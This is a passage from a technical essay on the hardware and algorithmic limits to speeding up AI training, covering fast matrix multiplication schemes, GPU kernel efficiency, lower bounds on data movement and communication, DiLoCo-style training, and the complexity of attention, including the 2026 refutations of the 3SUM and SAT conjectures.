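Programs can apply schemes other than Strassen's 2-by-2 scheme to blocks, and AI systems have helped to find some of them. AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind presented in 2022, learned by trial and error to build schemes with few products. One scheme it discovered multiplies a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-5 matrix with 47 products instead of 60.

AlphaEvolve can improve programs whose results a computer can score. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies a starting program and a scoring program. Language models propose changes, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known scheme for 38 and improved on it for 14. Its most famous scheme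 multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, about 2 per cent fewer than the 49 needed for two steps of Strassen's method.

Researchers can hardly improve the 3-by-3 case further. A scheme from the 1970s uses 23 products instead of 27, and *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) reports a recent proof that no scheme with whole-number coefficients can use fewer. Researchers can still reduce the additions. The original scheme needed 98 per step, and *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) gives a machine-checked version with 51. For one step on matrices with about 4,096 rows, this removes less than 0.1 per cent of all operations, although additions take up a larger share of the running time than of the operations.

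For 6-by-6 matrices, Kauers and colleagues noticed that some of the products in an earlier scheme share an input. They combined these into larger matrix products and applied the method again to those. This lowers the exponent from 2.8075 to 2.8019, just below Strassen's 2.8073. If the constant factors were equal, the new method would use less than 5 per cent fewer operations than Strassen's at n = 4,096. They calculate that it uses fewer operations than the schoolbook method from n = 1,000, but do not claim that a program would run faster at that size.

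Using fewer multiplications also doesn't guarantee a shorter running time. *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm Is Still Faster* (2023) found no advantage for AlphaTensor-like schemes over Strassen's original on a GPU. Zhu and colleagues found that, on the H20, schemes with larger blocks do best when a matrix product involves a lot of arithmetic per byte moved, and the schoolbook method does best when it involves little.

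### How close the best code comes to peak speed

The schoolbook method can still run closer to a chip's peak speed. In *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026), cuBLAS computed 16-bit products from a small Llama model at 1,448 to 1,562 trillion FLOP per second on a B200, or 64 to 69 per cent of the chip's peak. On the older H100, it reached 51 to 57 per cent. Both ranges are below the 80 to 85 per cent that *How To Scale Your Model* gives for large products.

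Little of this gap comes from idle hardware. Liu and colleagues report that the tensor cores are busy for about 95 per cent of clock cycles on large products. But the chip slows its clock to stay within its power limit, which is 1,000 watts on the B200. The running time is then roughly the energy used by the product divided by the power limit. Moving data takes energy, so it can slow the chip down even when it overlaps with the arithmetic and adds no cycles. In one 8-bit product with n = 8,192, data movement used 18 per cent of the energy. A new kernel (a program for one operation on a GPU) took 0.6 per cent more cycles than the best cuBLAS version but used 5.6 per cent less energy and ran 5.2 per cent faster.

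Liu and colleagues estimated the fastest possible speed under the power limit by combining lower bounds on data movement with measurements of the energy each kind of transfer uses. Over 60 matrix shapes on the B200, the best cuBLAS versions reached 86.3 per cent of that speed on average, and the new kernels reached 90.5 per cent. If the estimate is right, kernels could run at most 1.16 times as fast as cuBLAS on average. The estimate holds only for the schoolbook method on this chip, so a method with fewer multiplications could exceed the estimated speed.

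Attention kernels do about as well. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that, on texts of 32,768 tokens, FlashAttention-4, a leading attention kernel, reached 70 per cent of the B200's 16-bit peak and a new kernel reached 79 per cent. In that comparison, every token could attend to every other. When tokens could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, the new kernel's forward pass was 1.5 per cent slower than FlashAttention-4's.

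Attention also needs exponentials to turn scores into proportions, and separate circuits compute them. *Attn-QAT* (2026) points out that the B200 roughly doubled the H100's speed on matrix products but not on exponentials. Faster matrix units therefore help attention less and less. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a B300 was slightly slower than a GB200 on one long-text test, despite having 1.5 times its 4-bit matrix speed.

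### Whole training runs

Training runs fall much further below the chips' peak speed than single kernels do. Engineers measure this with model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the arithmetic the model requires divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Repeated calculations don't count toward the arithmetic the model requires.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 per cent for steady pretraining on B300 chips, and 18 per cent once the slow periods after restarts are included. *EngGPT2* (2026), on an open language model, reports an average of about 21 per cent in one large phase of training, with peaks of 31 per cent, but 8 per cent and below in later stages. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a higher range for frontier models, 40 to 70 per cent, taken from other publications.

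Much of the loss occurs between kernels, when chips exchange data or wait for each other. *AsyncHZP* (2025) compared two ways of dividing a model with 9 billion parameters among the same kind of chips. The better one raised MFU from 34 to 40 per cent, making training 1.2 times as fast. This speedup is as large as the best two-step Strassen code achieves on a single product, and it does not affect numerical accuracy.

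### Kernels written by AI

AI systems are well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check both the results and the speed. *MKEvolve* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, to write kernels for KernelBench, a set of test problems whose baseline is ordinary PyTorch code. In one set of runs, its best variant wrote correct code for all 100 problems that combine a few operations. It beat the baseline on 61 of them but doubled the speed on only four. On 50 whole-network problems, it beat the baseline on 29 and doubled the speed on two. Ordinary PyTorch code is easier to beat than code that experts have tuned for one operation.

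*CUDA-L2* (2025) used a harder baseline, cuBLAS. It combined language models with reinforcement learning to write half-precision matrix kernels for 1,000 combinations of sizes, from 64 to 16,384, and reported that they outperformed cuBLAS. On the B200, the power limit means that a schoolbook kernel, whether a person or an AI wrote it, could beat the best cuBLAS versions by at most 16 per cent on average.

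Google DeepMind gave one of the few figures for a real training run when it introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix product in the training of Gemini, Google's main language model. This made the kernel that computes the product 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of the training time.

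### The speed-up that remains on existing chips

These measurements allow a rough estimate of how much faster training could run without new chips or a different model. If cuBLAS reaches 69 per cent of the B200's advertised peak, which is 86 per cent of what the power limit allows, the schoolbook method could reach about 80 per cent of the advertised peak. Two steps of Strassen's method could then increase the speed by a further factor of at most 1.31.

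| MFU of the run now | Possible speed-up with the schoolbook method | With two steps of Strassen's method as well |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

*Upper limits for a training run on chips like the B200, calculated from the figures in the text.*

The estimate mixes 8-bit and 16-bit measurements and treats all the work as matrix products. It also assumes that chips never wait for each other and that Strassen's additions take no time, so the real limits are probably lower. Most of what an inefficient run could gain would come from organising the work better, and a well-run project has already made much of that gain.

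Going much further with known methods would require different chips. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) proposes circuits that carry out Strassen's method directly. By operation count, the method should beat the schoolbook method for matrices with about 16 rows or more, but earlier programs for ordinary processors needed roughly 900 to 20,000 rows to benefit. With suitable circuits, a chip could apply many more steps of Strassen's recursion. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the full recursion needs 2.5 times fewer operations than the schoolbook method, while two steps need 1.3 times fewer. That extra saving wouldn't be available in a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

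## How much data must move between memory and chips?

A chip can multiply two numbers only after both reach its arithmetic units, and most of a model's numbers sit in separate memory or on other chips. The amount of data that must be moved also has a proven minimum. For large matrix products, programs already come much closer to this minimum than to the minimum for arithmetic. The schoolbook method has a headroom of about a thousand in multiplications at n = 4,096, but well-organised code for it can have a headroom close to 1 in data movement.

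### The red-blue pebble game

Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, modelled a computer with a small fast memory and an unlimited slow one. On a GPU, these correspond roughly to the storage on the chip itself and the much larger memory beside it. They drew a computation as a graph, with a dot for every input and every result and an arrow from each value to the results that depend on it. A red pebble on a dot means that the value is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The game begins with blue pebbles on the inputs and ends with blue pebbles on the outputs. The player has four moves:

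- Read: put a red pebble on a dot that has a blue one.
- Write: put a blue pebble on a dot that has a red one.
- Compute: put a red pebble on a dot if every dot with an arrow into it has a red pebble.
- Delete: remove any pebble.

Fast memory holds S numbers, so at most S red pebbles can be on the graph at once. Only reads and writes are counted. The smallest count over all possible games is a lower bound for every order in which a program could do the operations, even if the program computes a value twice to avoid storing it.

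We can find the minimum data movement for schoolbook multiplication by dividing a game into phases of S reads and writes each. In one phase, the program can use at most 2S input numbers, S already in fast memory and S that it reads. It can also contribute to at most 2S entries of the result, because each contribution must either be in fast memory when the phase ends or be written to slow memory during the phase.

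Geometry then limits the number of multiplications in a phase. The schoolbook method multiplies the entry of A in row i and column k by the entry of B in row k and column j, and adds the product to the entry of C in row i and column j. Each such multiplication corresponds to the point (i, j, k) in a cube. The entries of A, B and C that a set of multiplications involves correspond to the shadows of its points on three walls of the cube. Loomis and Whitney proved in 1949 that a set with shadows of sizes a, b and c has at most √(abc) points. For example, a block of 10 by 10 by 10 points has three shadows of 100 points each and contains exactly √(100 × 100 × 100) = 1,000 points.

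No shadow in a phase is larger than 2S, so a phase contains at most (2S)^(3/2) multiplications. The whole product takes n³ multiplications, so it needs at least n³/(2S)^(3/2) phases. Each phase has S transfers, which makes the total at least about 0.35n³/√S. Hong and Kung found the same rate of growth by counting rows, but did not work out the constant. Because S appears under a square root, halving this minimum takes four times as much fast memory.

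### The exact constant

Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017) raised the constant to 2 in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*. They first counted only reads and let R, the number of reads in a phase, vary. A phase can involve at most S + R numbers from the three matrices, and it allows the most multiplications, ((S + R)/3)^(3/2), when a third of those numbers come from each matrix. The bound is strongest when R = 2S. Each phase then contains at most S^(3/2) multiplications, so the whole product needs at least about 2n³/√S reads. Including writes and allowing for numbers that are in fast memory at the start or end gives a lower bound of 2n³/√S − 3S on reads and writes combined.

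A simple blocked program almost achieves this. It keeps a square block of C, with √S − 1 rows and columns, in fast memory. It then reads a piece of one column of A and a piece of one row of B, multiplies every number in the first piece by every number in the second, and adds the products to the block. Each pair of pieces takes 2(√S − 1) reads and allows (√S − 1)² multiplications. For n = 16,384 and a fast memory of about a million numbers, by Smith and colleagues' formulas, this program moves about 3 per cent more data than the minimum, so no other ordering of the schoolbook method can save more than that.

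### Which limit applies on a current chip

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP, or 8.8 × 10¹² FLOP when n = 16,384. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU would need 2.2 milliseconds at its 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The minimum time for moving data depends on how much fast memory the program can use. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) lists on-chip storage for 487 million 16-bit numbers in a server with eight H100s, or about 61 million per GPU. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that a Rubin GPU has as much on-chip storage as an H100.

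| Numbers in fast memory | Minimum traffic | Time at 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 69 GB | 3.6 ms |
| 1,048,576 | 17 GB | 0.9 ms |
| 61 million | 1.9 GB | 0.1 ms |

*Data movement for a 16-bit product with n = 16,384, calculated from the formula of Smith and colleagues. The arithmetic takes 2.2 ms.*

With all the on-chip storage in use, arithmetic takes about 22 times as long as the minimum data movement, so arithmetic limits the speed. The two would take equal time if fast memory held only about 174,000 numbers, or a third of a megabyte.

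The first row corresponds to a program that computes the result in 256-by-256 tiles, as cuBLAS does on the B200, but fetches the inputs for each tile separately from main memory. Moving the data would then take longer than the arithmetic. Programs avoid this by computing many tiles at once and sharing their inputs through the chip's cache.

Engineers don't always minimize data movement. Smith and colleagues found that Goto's algorithm, the basis of leading matrix code for ordinary processors, moves close to the minimum amount of data for one level of cache but far more than the minimum for a larger, slower one. The excess didn't matter because main memory was fast enough to handle it. On GPUs, moving less data can still save some energy and time, but a better order of operations can't make a large matrix product several times as fast.

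### Strassen's method moves less data

The geometric proof depends on each multiplication using one entry of A and one of B. Strassen's method multiplies sums of entries, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Ballard, Demmel and colleagues (2011), in *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication*, instead studied the shape of the method's computation graph. They showed that any fairly small group of operations has many arrows to or from the rest of the graph. A program must therefore move many values in or out during each phase, whichever operations it puts there.

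Their minimum traffic grows like S(n/√S)^ω₀, where ω₀ is the method's exponent. For the schoolbook method ω₀ is 3, which gives n³/√S again, and for Strassen's it is log₂ 7. A recursive program that halves the matrices until the blocks fit in fast memory matches this growth. With n = 16,384 and a fast memory of S = 1,048,576 numbers, n/√S is 16. The formula then gives 4,096S for the schoolbook method and 2,401S for Strassen's, so Strassen's would move 1.7 times less data if the constant factors were equal.

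The proof assumes that the program never computes an intermediate value twice, and it covers only one family of recursive methods. *Communication lower bounds for nested bilinear algorithms* (2021) later derived bounds for Strassen's products that also hold for other computation graphs. Ballard and colleagues point out that bounds that cover every possible method of solving a problem are much harder to find. A new algorithm with a lower exponent could therefore reduce both the arithmetic and the amount of data moved.

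### Products spread over many chips

Irony and Toledo extended the argument to P processors, each with memory for S numbers, in *Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed-Memory Matrix Multiplication*, whose final version they published with Alexander Tiskin in 2004. At least one processor must do n³/P of the schoolbook multiplications, and the phase argument applies to that processor. According to *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019), the published bound is n³/(2√2 P√S) − S numbers sent or received.

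Extra memory can reduce this traffic. If the processors together have little more memory than they need to store the matrices once, each can hold about n²/P numbers, and the bound grows like n²/√P. If they store about P^(1/3) copies of the inputs, the bound falls to about n²/P^(2/3). On 4,096 processors, storing 16 copies would reduce the traffic per processor by a factor of about four.

Beyond a certain point, storing more copies of the data doesn't reduce communication. *Strong Scaling of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms and Memory-Independent Communication Lower Bounds* (Ballard, Demmel and colleagues, 2012) gave lower bounds that hold however much memory the processors have. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (2022) found the exact constants for the schoolbook method and showed that a known algorithm achieves them.

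These bounds limit how far a developer can speed up a matrix product by adding chips. Doubling the number of chips halves each chip's arithmetic but reduces its data traffic by a factor of only about 1.6, even with unlimited memory. With enough chips, exchanging data takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

### Adding up gradients

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each worker, which may be one GPU or a whole server, has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, showing how the error would change with that parameter. Before the next step, every worker needs the sum of all the gradients. Computing this sum and sending it to every worker is called an all-reduce.

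Giving p workers the sum of their gradients takes at least 2(p − 1) messages for each number in the gradient. No worker can know the total before p − 1 messages have passed, because the contributions of the other p − 1 workers must reach that worker. The others then each need at least one more message to learn the total. If the workers share the load equally, each receives at least 2(p − 1)/p times the size of the gradient, or almost twice its size when p is large. Patarasuk and Yuan prove this minimum by induction in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, assuming that the numbers are independent and uncompressed.

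They also describe an algorithm, ring all-reduce, that achieves the lower bound exactly. With four workers, the algorithm arranges them in a circle and cuts each worker's gradient into four chunks. In each of the first three rounds, every worker passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that chunk. Each worker then has one finished chunk, summed across all four workers. In three more rounds, the workers pass the finished chunks around the circle. Every worker has then sent six quarters of a gradient, which is 2(p − 1)/p for p = 4.

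The headroom in traffic is therefore 1, but the number of rounds grows with the number of workers, and each round adds a delay. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (2024) presents a method that keeps traffic at the minimum and completes the adding stage in about log₂ p rounds for p workers. With 1,000 workers, that is 10 rounds instead of 999.

If the network's switches can add numbers, each worker sends its gradient once and receives the sum once, which roughly halves its traffic. The total number of messages doesn't fall below 2(p − 1), because the switches send and receive messages too. The saving requires these switches, so software alone can't provide it.

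The example model from the first section has 17 billion parameters, and its gradient takes up 34 GB in a 16-bit format. In an all-reduce among many servers, each server must therefore receive at least about 69 GB. This takes 0.17 seconds at 400 GB per second, the rate implied by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures for a server with eight H100s. If each training step uses 4 million tokens, the arithmetic takes 0.52 seconds on 100 servers at peak speed and 0.17 seconds on 300. Beyond about 300 servers, data parallelism on its own can hardly make the step any faster.

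### The largest possible training run

Developers also split the model itself by dividing each weight matrix among chips, putting different layers on different chips or, in a mixture of experts, different experts on different chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled combinations of all these methods to estimate how large a three-month training run could be before data movement left chips idle.

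The proposed explanation for this limit resembles the reasoning behind the bounds for matrix products. When a matrix is split into smaller pieces, each chip does less arithmetic per number it receives. A server that holds a d-by-d block of a weight matrix and processes b tokens performs 6d²b multiply-and-add steps but receives about 8db numbers over the network. A server with eight H100s can keep its arithmetic units busy only if d is at least about 26,000, though faster links between servers would lower this minimum.

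"Data movement limits to frontier model training" estimates that when dense models are trained on H100s, utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain once the training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. When the paper appeared in November 2024, 10²⁸ FLOP was about a hundred times the largest run to date, and it projected that developers would reach that scale in about three years if growth continued.

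Latency, the delay before even a tiny operation finishes, sets a second limit. Suppose a model has 100 blocks, each with two matrix products in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each product takes at least 9 microseconds including communication. A training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are, so a three-month run can have at most 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Under these assumptions, the largest training run that could finish in three months would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

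This is an estimate, not a theorem about training. It depends on the square of the number of tokens per step divided by the number of layers. Larger steps help only up to a critical batch size, beyond which extra text barely improves the gradient. Researchers disagree about how quickly that size grows with the model. Under a more optimistic rule for that growth, utilisation begins to fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that hardware interconnects could raise this threshold by at most two orders of magnitude, while better learning algorithms could raise it by many more.

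The same calculation also gives a minimum length for training runs in a software intelligence explosion. If tokens per step and depth stay the same, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least about 14 hours. But finishing that quickly would require some 20 million H100s at full speed. With fewer chips, arithmetic speed would limit the run before latency did.

Real clusters can run into trouble much earlier. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that production training jobs often speed up well on a few servers and then level off. It traces many of these failures to the network, including factors other than peak bandwidth. Hardware faults, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out, are another problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With ordinary data parallelism, the cluster spent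 only 58 per cent of its time on useful work, even though the software could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

### Training with fewer exchanges

If every training step ends with an all-reduce, ring all-reduce already moves the minimum amount of data, so moving less means changing the training algorithm to need fewer all-reduces. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) does this by dividing the chips into groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model independently for many steps. The groups then average the changes in their weights since the last shared version and use that average to update it. The update uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous changes and gives better models than plain averaging of the weights.

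If the groups exchange weights every H steps, traffic between them falls by a factor of about H, though the lower bound still holds for every exchange. The groups' weights diverge between exchanges, so the final weights differ from those that ordinary training would produce. Only experiments can show whether the resulting model is as good.

In the original test, eight workers matched fully synchronised training with 500 times less communication. If two data centres trained the example model together and each step took half a second, sharing gradients after every step would require about 550 gigabits per second in each direction. With 500 times less communication, the average would be 1.1 gigabits per second.

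In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), DiLoCo reached a lower loss (prediction error) than data parallelism on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, while reducing communication more than a hundredfold.

In the original DiLoCo, all the groups still exchange their whole models at once and wait for one another. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments while training continues, which lowers the peak traffic. In the Google team's Decoupled DiLoCo, the groups no longer wait for one another. A central program combines fragments from whichever groups are ready, and a failed group can rejoin later.

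The team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using Decoupled DiLoCo, and again using data parallelism. Without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. It needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, it raised the share of useful time from 58 to 88 per cent, which would make training about 1.5 times as fast.

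Fewer exchanges can reduce quality. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), DiLoCo reduces communication, but the groups' changes combine less well. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange with an approximate one, and found that keeping the chips busier made training less stable. Fewer exchanges do not always reduce quality, however. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which adjusts the time between exchanges during training, used 73 exchanges where DiLoCo used 100, and its loss on new text was slightly lower, at 2.784 instead of 2.802. The effect on total running time was less clear.

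These methods don't reduce the arithmetic in a training run, so they can't speed up a cluster whose chips are already busy. Their larger benefit is that one run can use chips in different places or of different generations. In one of the Google team's experiments, a run started with four groups of chips and could intermittently use twelve more. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62 per cent of the original time, compared with 80 per cent for data parallelism. Software of this kind could therefore increase the number of chips available to a single project, even if the world's stock of chips stayed fixed.

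The largest models in these tests had about 10 billion parameters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) notes that the exact overhead at the scale of leading models is unknown. In its simulations, splitting a run among several sites added little to the total computation unless there were many sites with limited memory and slow connections.

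## Must attention cost the square of the context length?

A transformer also has to match each token with the others in its context, and the usual method takes work that grows with the square of the context length. Nobody has proved that this growth is unavoidable. Theorists have shown only that it follows from certain conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted the best known of them.

Each attention layer has several heads, which work with short lists of d numbers, often 128. For a context of n tokens, a head has n queries, n keys and n values. A query q and a key k have a score, q·k, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. (Models usually divide this by √d.) The head's output for q is a weighted average of the values:

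(e^(q·k₁)v₁ + … + e^(q·kₙ)vₙ) / (e^(q·k₁) + … + e^(q·kₙ))

The exponentials make every weight positive and allow a high-scoring token to dominate. Computing all n² scores takes 2n²d FLOP, and adding up the weighted values takes another 2n²d. With 32,768 tokens and d = 128, the total is about 550 billion FLOP per head.

Any method must read the queries, keys and values and write the outputs, which together contain 4nd numbers. Nobody has proved a much higher minimum that covers every method. Relative to this minimum, the headroom is a factor of n, or 32,768, but most of it reflects how hard such proofs are. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that theorists can't yet show that any problem with easily checked solutions needs general circuits whose size grows faster than the input.

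A program that computes every score needs at least n² operations, which is a higher bound. With d = 128 and n = 32,768, d is less than the square root of n, so the new exponents for rectangular products would in principle bring the count close to n², saving a factor of about d. To use fewer than n² operations, a program has to avoid computing most of the scores.

### Attention's share of the work

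The earlier formula for attention's share of training, T/(8D) times the work on the weights, counts all n² pairs of tokens. In most language models, a token attends only to the ones before it, so a kernel that skips the rest does half as much work.

| Context length | Attention's share, all pairs | Share, earlier tokens only | Speed-up if attention were free | Speed-up if each token attended to at most 2,048 others |
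|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 6% | 3% | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| 8,192 | 20% | 11% | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| 32,768 | 50% | 33% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 131,072 | 80% | 67% | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1,048,576 | 97% | 94% | 17 | 16 |

*Shares of training arithmetic, calculated for the first section's example model. Both speed-ups assume a kernel that skips later tokens, and the last column leaves out the work of choosing which tokens to attend to.*

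A developer who trains this model on texts of 8,192 tokens can gain at most 13 per cent from a better attention algorithm, but at a million tokens, attention accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic.

### The link to orthogonal vectors

The conditional bounds on attention come from a search problem. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether any vector in the first list is orthogonal to any vector in the second, meaning that there is no position where both have a 1. Exhaustive search checks all n² pairs. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above 0, even when the length of the vectors is only a constant times log n.

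A fast attention program would solve this problem. The queries are the vectors in the first list. The keys are the vectors in the second list multiplied by −2 ln n, and each has the value 1. One extra key, all zeros, has the value 0. An orthogonal pair has a score of 0, which gives it a weight of 1 before normalization. Any other pair scores −2 ln n or less, so its weight is at most 1/n². The extra key always has a weight of 1. The output is at least 1/2 for a query with an orthogonal partner and at most 1/n for a query without one. Even a rough approximation can distinguish the two, so computing attention in n^1.9 steps would refute the conjecture.

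Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved bounds of this kind for exact and approximate attention whenever d grows faster than log n. Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, then found where attention becomes hard when d grows like log n, the scores are divided by d, and the outputs must be very accurate. If the entries of the queries and keys stay well below √log n, attention can be computed in nearly linear time. Once the entries reach a constant multiple of √log n, no method can compute it in n^(2−ε) steps for any constant ε > 0, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about logic problems.

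Entries of size B give scores of at most about B², so the threshold corresponds to scores of about log n. For one token to outweigh all the others combined in a context of 32,768 tokens, its score has to be about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,768) higher than theirs. Below the threshold, a head can therefore only blend many tokens.

Blending takes little compute because a polynomial can replace the exponential. For tiny scores, eˣ is close to 1 + x. The numerator of the attention formula then becomes the sum of all the values plus a second sum, in which q multiplies a table built from the keys and values. Neither the first sum nor the table depends on q, so a program can compute them once and use them for every query. Larger scores need polynomials with more terms, and near the threshold the number of terms becomes too large for this to help. Trained models have heads that put nearly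 all their weight on a single token, so the models can't rely on small scores.

Another way to avoid quadratic time is to keep d small. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm that works for scores of any size. Its running time grows roughly as n^(2 − 2/(k + 1)), where k is d/2 rounded down. That is nearly linear when d is 2 or 3, and about n^(4/3) when d is 4 or 5. But at d = 128 the exponent is 1.97, which would save a factor of only 1.4 with 32,768 tokens, even before counting the logarithmic factors the formula omits.

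Huang and Chen also show why it would be hard to lower the exponent in attention's running time. If a program sharpens the scores and uses the keys as values, it can find each query's highest score from the attention output. A faster attention algorithm would therefore also find the largest inner product faster, and geometers have not improved the exponent for that problem since the 1990s.

### The conjectures that fell in October 2026

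The first hypotheses to be refuted were the 3SUM hypothesis and a similar one about all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The textbook method for APSP takes about n³ steps for n points. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, whose 3SUM result the first section described, also lowered this exponent from 3 to 2.9995. If the constant factors were equal, this would save less than 1 per cent of the work on a network of a million points.

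Both results come from one algorithm, which computes selected entries of the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. It follows a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. Theorists had already restated this problem as a question about triangles in sparse graphs and shown that a fast solution would give fast solutions to 3SUM and APSP. They had taken this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, and many regarded it as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Once the new algorithm was found, the same proofs yielded dozens more. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) soon presented a version for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain.

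SETH concerns satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find out whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. In k-SAT, each clause has at most k parts. Exhaustive search tries 2ⁿ settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that 3-SAT takes 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above 0. SETH is the stronger conjecture that, as k grows, the running time of the best possible method for k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ.

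OpenAI announced an algorithm on 26 October that refutes both, and Anthropic independently announced another. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. As n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a formula of two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight true/false settings satisfy both. Because the clauses share x₂, a program can't count for each clause separately and multiply the counts. The algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the second clause involves only x₃, so the formula splits into two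 parts with counts of 3 and 1, whose product is 3. Between these points the total follows the line 5 − 2T. A program that knows the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 can extend the line back to T = 0 to get the answer, 5. For large formulas, the algorithm mixes many variables at once, finds values of T at which the formula nearly splits into small groups, and reconstructs a more complicated curve.

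OpenAI's two algorithms have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster one performs exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the proof and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an advantage over exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

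### Why the orthogonal vectors conjecture survived

A reduction that Ryan Williams published in 2005 shows that the orthogonal vectors conjecture follows from SETH. The reduction splits the n variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one position per clause, which is 0 if the setting satisfies the clause on its own and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, which means that the vectors are orthogonal. Each half produces a list of N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so a method that found an orthogonal pair in N^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps.

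A fast method for orthogonal vectors would therefore refute SETH, but refuting SETH wouldn't necessarily give such a method, because an arbitrary list of vectors need not come from a small SAT formula. Chukhin reports that the new SAT algorithms aren't known to give a faster method for orthogonal vectors, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams list it among the few central problems that their algorithm doesn't speed up. The best known method, for vectors of length c log n, takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so its exponent approaches the 2 of exhaustive search as c grows.

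Chukhin proved unconditionally that the conjecture holds for constant-depth circuits, in which a signal passes through only a fixed number of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs. At every fixed depth, such circuits need at least n^(2−ε) gates for vectors whose length is a large enough power of log n. Exhaustive search is a circuit of depth three. General programs can do far more than these circuits, so the theorem supports the conjecture but doesn't come close to proving it.

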